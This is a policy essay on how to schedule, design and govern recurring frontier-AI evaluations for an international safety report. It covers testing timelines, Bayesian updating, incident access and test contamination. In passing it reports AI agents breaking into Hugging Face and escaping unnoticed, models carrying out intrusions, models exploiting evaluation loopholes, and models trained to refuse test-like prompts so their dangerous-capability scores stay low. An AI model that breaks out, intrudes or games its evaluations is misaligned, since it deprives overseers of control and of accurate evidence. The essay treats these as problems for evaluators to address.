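The planning phase for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. On the same calendar, testers would fix the protocol two months before the writers finished planning, so the testers would have to guess what the report needed, as CMIP's organisers do. Reusing most of the previous year's protocol would greatly reduce this problem.

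The publication date isn't secure either, because each full edition so far has preceded a summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026) notes that summit hosts have been announced through 2028, but the summits still rely on an ad hoc secretariat and agendas set by each host. It recommends a more durable secretariat and additional technical meetings. Testers could use a technical meeting each spring to agree on the protocol.

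If the list of models closed on 1 September 2026, when testing began, it would include GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had already examined by June. It would leave out GPT-6 Astra, which came out a few days later, and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later that month. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, even when both used the same harness. An edition published in February 2027 could therefore give ministers a seriously outdated picture of OpenAI's technology.

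Closing the list at the end of September would include both models but leave only a month for testing. Running fewer tests on models released after the list closes seems better. Testers could evaluate any important model released by the end of October as briefly as METR evaluated Opus 5.5, and label the results provisional. They would still miss models released in November and any that developers used only internally.

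Some delay is unavoidable. Five and a half months pass between testing on 1 September and publication in mid-February. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.6 months, as in the recent trend the UN panel reported, it will grow by a factor of 2^(5.5/4.6), or about 2.3, in that time. Writers could print the trend next to the result so that readers don't assume the September figure still holds in February.

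### Updates after a release or an incident

Most experts at the workshop on AI risk modelling wanted estimates to change with the evidence. Some of the mathematical models they discussed make this fairly easy. Jackson and colleagues explain that in a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of different events, analysts can revise an estimate as results arrive from benchmarks, attempts to break an AI model's safeguards, or real incidents.

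Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. They then give it a test that a model with this ability would pass 90% of the time, and a model without it 30% of the time. If the model passes, the new estimate is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

The calculation takes seconds once the experts have agreed on the inputs. An assessment report takes much longer to update, because its writers have to agree on the wording and reviewers need time to comment.

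Between July and September 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models, and Astra and Opus 5.5 came out. Each of these four events could reasonably have triggered an update. A panel of 40 people that seeks broad consensus could not have produced four careful reports in three months, and testers would have had no common deadline to plan for.

A stricter trigger, such as a large jump in capability, would produce fewer updates, but developers could avoid it by releasing several small upgrades instead. A looser trigger would work if it led only to testing. Whenever a developer released a new top model, testers would run the existing protocol and publish the scores with a short explanation. The writers would leave their full judgement for the annual edition, but could issue a Key Update or a thematic brief if a result was alarming enough. The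 Safety Report's Key Updates have covered narrower subjects before, such as technical safeguards in *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025).

Investigating an incident requires information that standard evaluations don't provide. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators needed OpenAI's logs, because a standard hacking test would have revealed little about how the agents got out or why nobody stopped them. OECD's *Safer together* suggests that AI safety institutes prepare for incidents by agreeing on procedures for sharing data, testing jointly and communicating in an emergency. Governments would have to negotiate those procedures in advance, because a company in a crisis has little time to discuss access with several governments.

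### Who should define the tests

A report's writers know which of their conclusions lacked support, so they are well placed to decide what questions the evaluations should answer, but they are less suited to writing the tests. The 2026 report covered subjects from fraud to jobs, and most of its writers have probably never built an evaluation harness. Pouget and colleagues would let policymakers endorse the scope of the questions an independent report considers, but leave the rest to scientists. That limit seems sensible for tests too, because a government that could choose the tasks could make them easier for its own companies.

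AI safety institutes have practical experience running evaluations. The British institute, UK AISI, is coordinating their network in 2026. It reports growing agreement among the institutes on core principles for evaluations and planned more detailed guidance on best practice for later in the year. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* includes a recurring evaluation campaign with the French research bodies Inria and LNE in its list of one institute's tasks. An institute with that task could run a fixed set of tests without taking on a new role.

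Researchers at the Oxford Martin School went further and proposed that the institutes also write the assessment. According to Scholefield and colleagues, they recommended that institutes worldwide collaborate on annual or biannual reports. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises the expert workshop that produced the proposal. Participants also saw roles for the institutes in testing models, developing standards and coordinating outside groups. If the same organisations ran the tests and wrote the report, they could settle the schedule among themselves.

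An institute may be able to run tests that need deep access or security clearance only on models from its own country, so for a joint report the institutes would have to accept results they could not reproduce. The institutes also represent a small group of friendly governments. When Pouget and colleagues compared possible hosts for a report on advanced AI, they rated the institutes' network weak on global inclusiveness. They rated the OECD strong on competence but mixed on everything else. They rated the International Science Council, a non-governmental association of scientific bodies, strong on independence and inclusiveness, though it often depends on funding for individual projects. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The Chinese government might reasonably distrust a comparison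 of Chinese and American models if no Chinese organisation had helped to design the tests.

A scientific body could at least settle which tests are good. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, an annual AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, should lead efforts to reach scientific consensus on AI policy, and uses the choice of evaluations as an example. Researchers would consider whether a test reliably measures what it is meant to and how much it costs to run. They might also find that no test is good enough, for instance in biosecurity, which would be useful to know. He suggests that NeurIPS start with cheap pilots: a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

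Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is not the conference's job. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that deciding which evaluations to trust depends on scientific expertise. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists disagreed as well, and that people with opposite views of AI's risks can still agree on how to measure them. This second reply is fairly convincing for tests of mathematics or programming. It may be less convincing for tests for loss of control, because researchers who disagree about whether the danger is real will probably also disagree about what would count as a sign of it.

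NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, and Bommasani acknowledges that companies have an interest in the outcome. He thinks the conference can manage this the way it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can usually pass a paper to someone else, whereas a developer's employees would have an interest in almost every decision about which tests to use.

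The best arrangement is probably for the report's authors to set the questions, a group of researchers like the one Bommasani proposes to judge which tests can answer them, and the institutes to write and try out the protocols. Bommasani's working group would present its conclusions at the conference in December, about two months before they are needed under the schedule above.

### Keeping assessors apart from testers

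The main reason to keep assessors separate from those who produce the evidence is that people who have spent a year developing a test will find it hard to conclude that it measured the wrong thing. The same reason applies to commissioned work, because writers who asked for a study will be reluctant to leave it out. Strict separation would also make the report's verdict more useful as a second opinion.

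The argument against separating the people who test models from those who write the assessment is that the people who have run a test usually know it best. An outside expert might never have suspected the fault that the institutes found behind Singapore's mathematics score. An assessment that excluded everyone who tests frontier models would lose many of the people best able to spot a bad result. Climate modellers also write parts of IPCC reports.

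People who designed, ran or paid for a test could explain it to the writers and correct factual errors, as long as someone else decided how much weight to give it. The Safety Report has more than 30 writers, so it could manage this. Its use of the OECD scenarios would not have met this standard, because both of its lead writers contributed to the OECD's paper and then helped decide how the report used it. This did little harm because the scenarios did not rank companies. A test that ranked one developer's model above another's would need stricter treatment.

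The Oxford Martin proposal would make even this difficult, because each institute would be both tester and author. Institutes could address this by assessing only one another's tests, but they work together closely and might hesitate to embarrass a partner.

### Training towards the test

If the same tests appear every year and their results are prominent, developers will prepare for them. They might train a model on leaked questions, or on thousands of similar tasks, so that its scores rise faster than its usefulness. Models can also find shortcuts that their developers didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations.

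Testers can keep the tasks private and replace some of them each year. They can then compare a model's scores on old and new tasks. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 reused tasks and 60 of 100 fresh ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 6.3 points

A gap of 20 points is more than three times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the fresh tasks might be harder. To check, testers can run an older model whose training ended before either group of tasks came into use. If it scores about the same on both groups, exposure during training probably raised the new model's score on the reused tasks.

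This reply deals well with leaked questions, but only partly with training on similar tasks, which can raise scores on the fresh questions too. It also works better for ordinary capabilities than for dangerous ones. A developer wants a high score in mathematics but a low score in weapons design, and can get the low score by training the model to refuse anything that resembles the test. Fresh questions in the same style won't expose that, so testers would have to vary the style as well, or get access to the model without its safeguards.

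### Measuring what is easy to measure

The other objection to a fixed set is that it steers research towards subjects with convenient scores. If an international report publishes a table of hacking scores every year, a young researcher has more reason to improve the hacking test than to study how people come to depend on AI companions. Bommasani describes a related criticism of the IPCC, that its search for consensus favours expected outcomes with numerical estimates and may downplay extreme possibilities. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks.

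Supporters of a fixed set can reply that convenient scores already shape research. Developers advertise benchmark results, and both AI assessments rely on a few well-known tests. A group choosing tests for policymakers is unlikely to choose worse ones than a group choosing them for product launches. But a poor choice could become much harder to reverse, because an assessment gives authority to the tests it uses, and every later edition has a reason to keep them for comparison.

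The organisers could limit the damage by keeping the fixed set small and reserving part of the budget for questions that have no established test. Righetti's method would help them choose those questions. He suggests starting with evidence that would persuade policymakers a model was dangerous, even if nobody could safely or affordably collect it, and working back to a practical test. For biological weapons, that evidence might be a randomised uplift study in which novices try to make a weapon. No one should run that study, but testers could measure whether a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.
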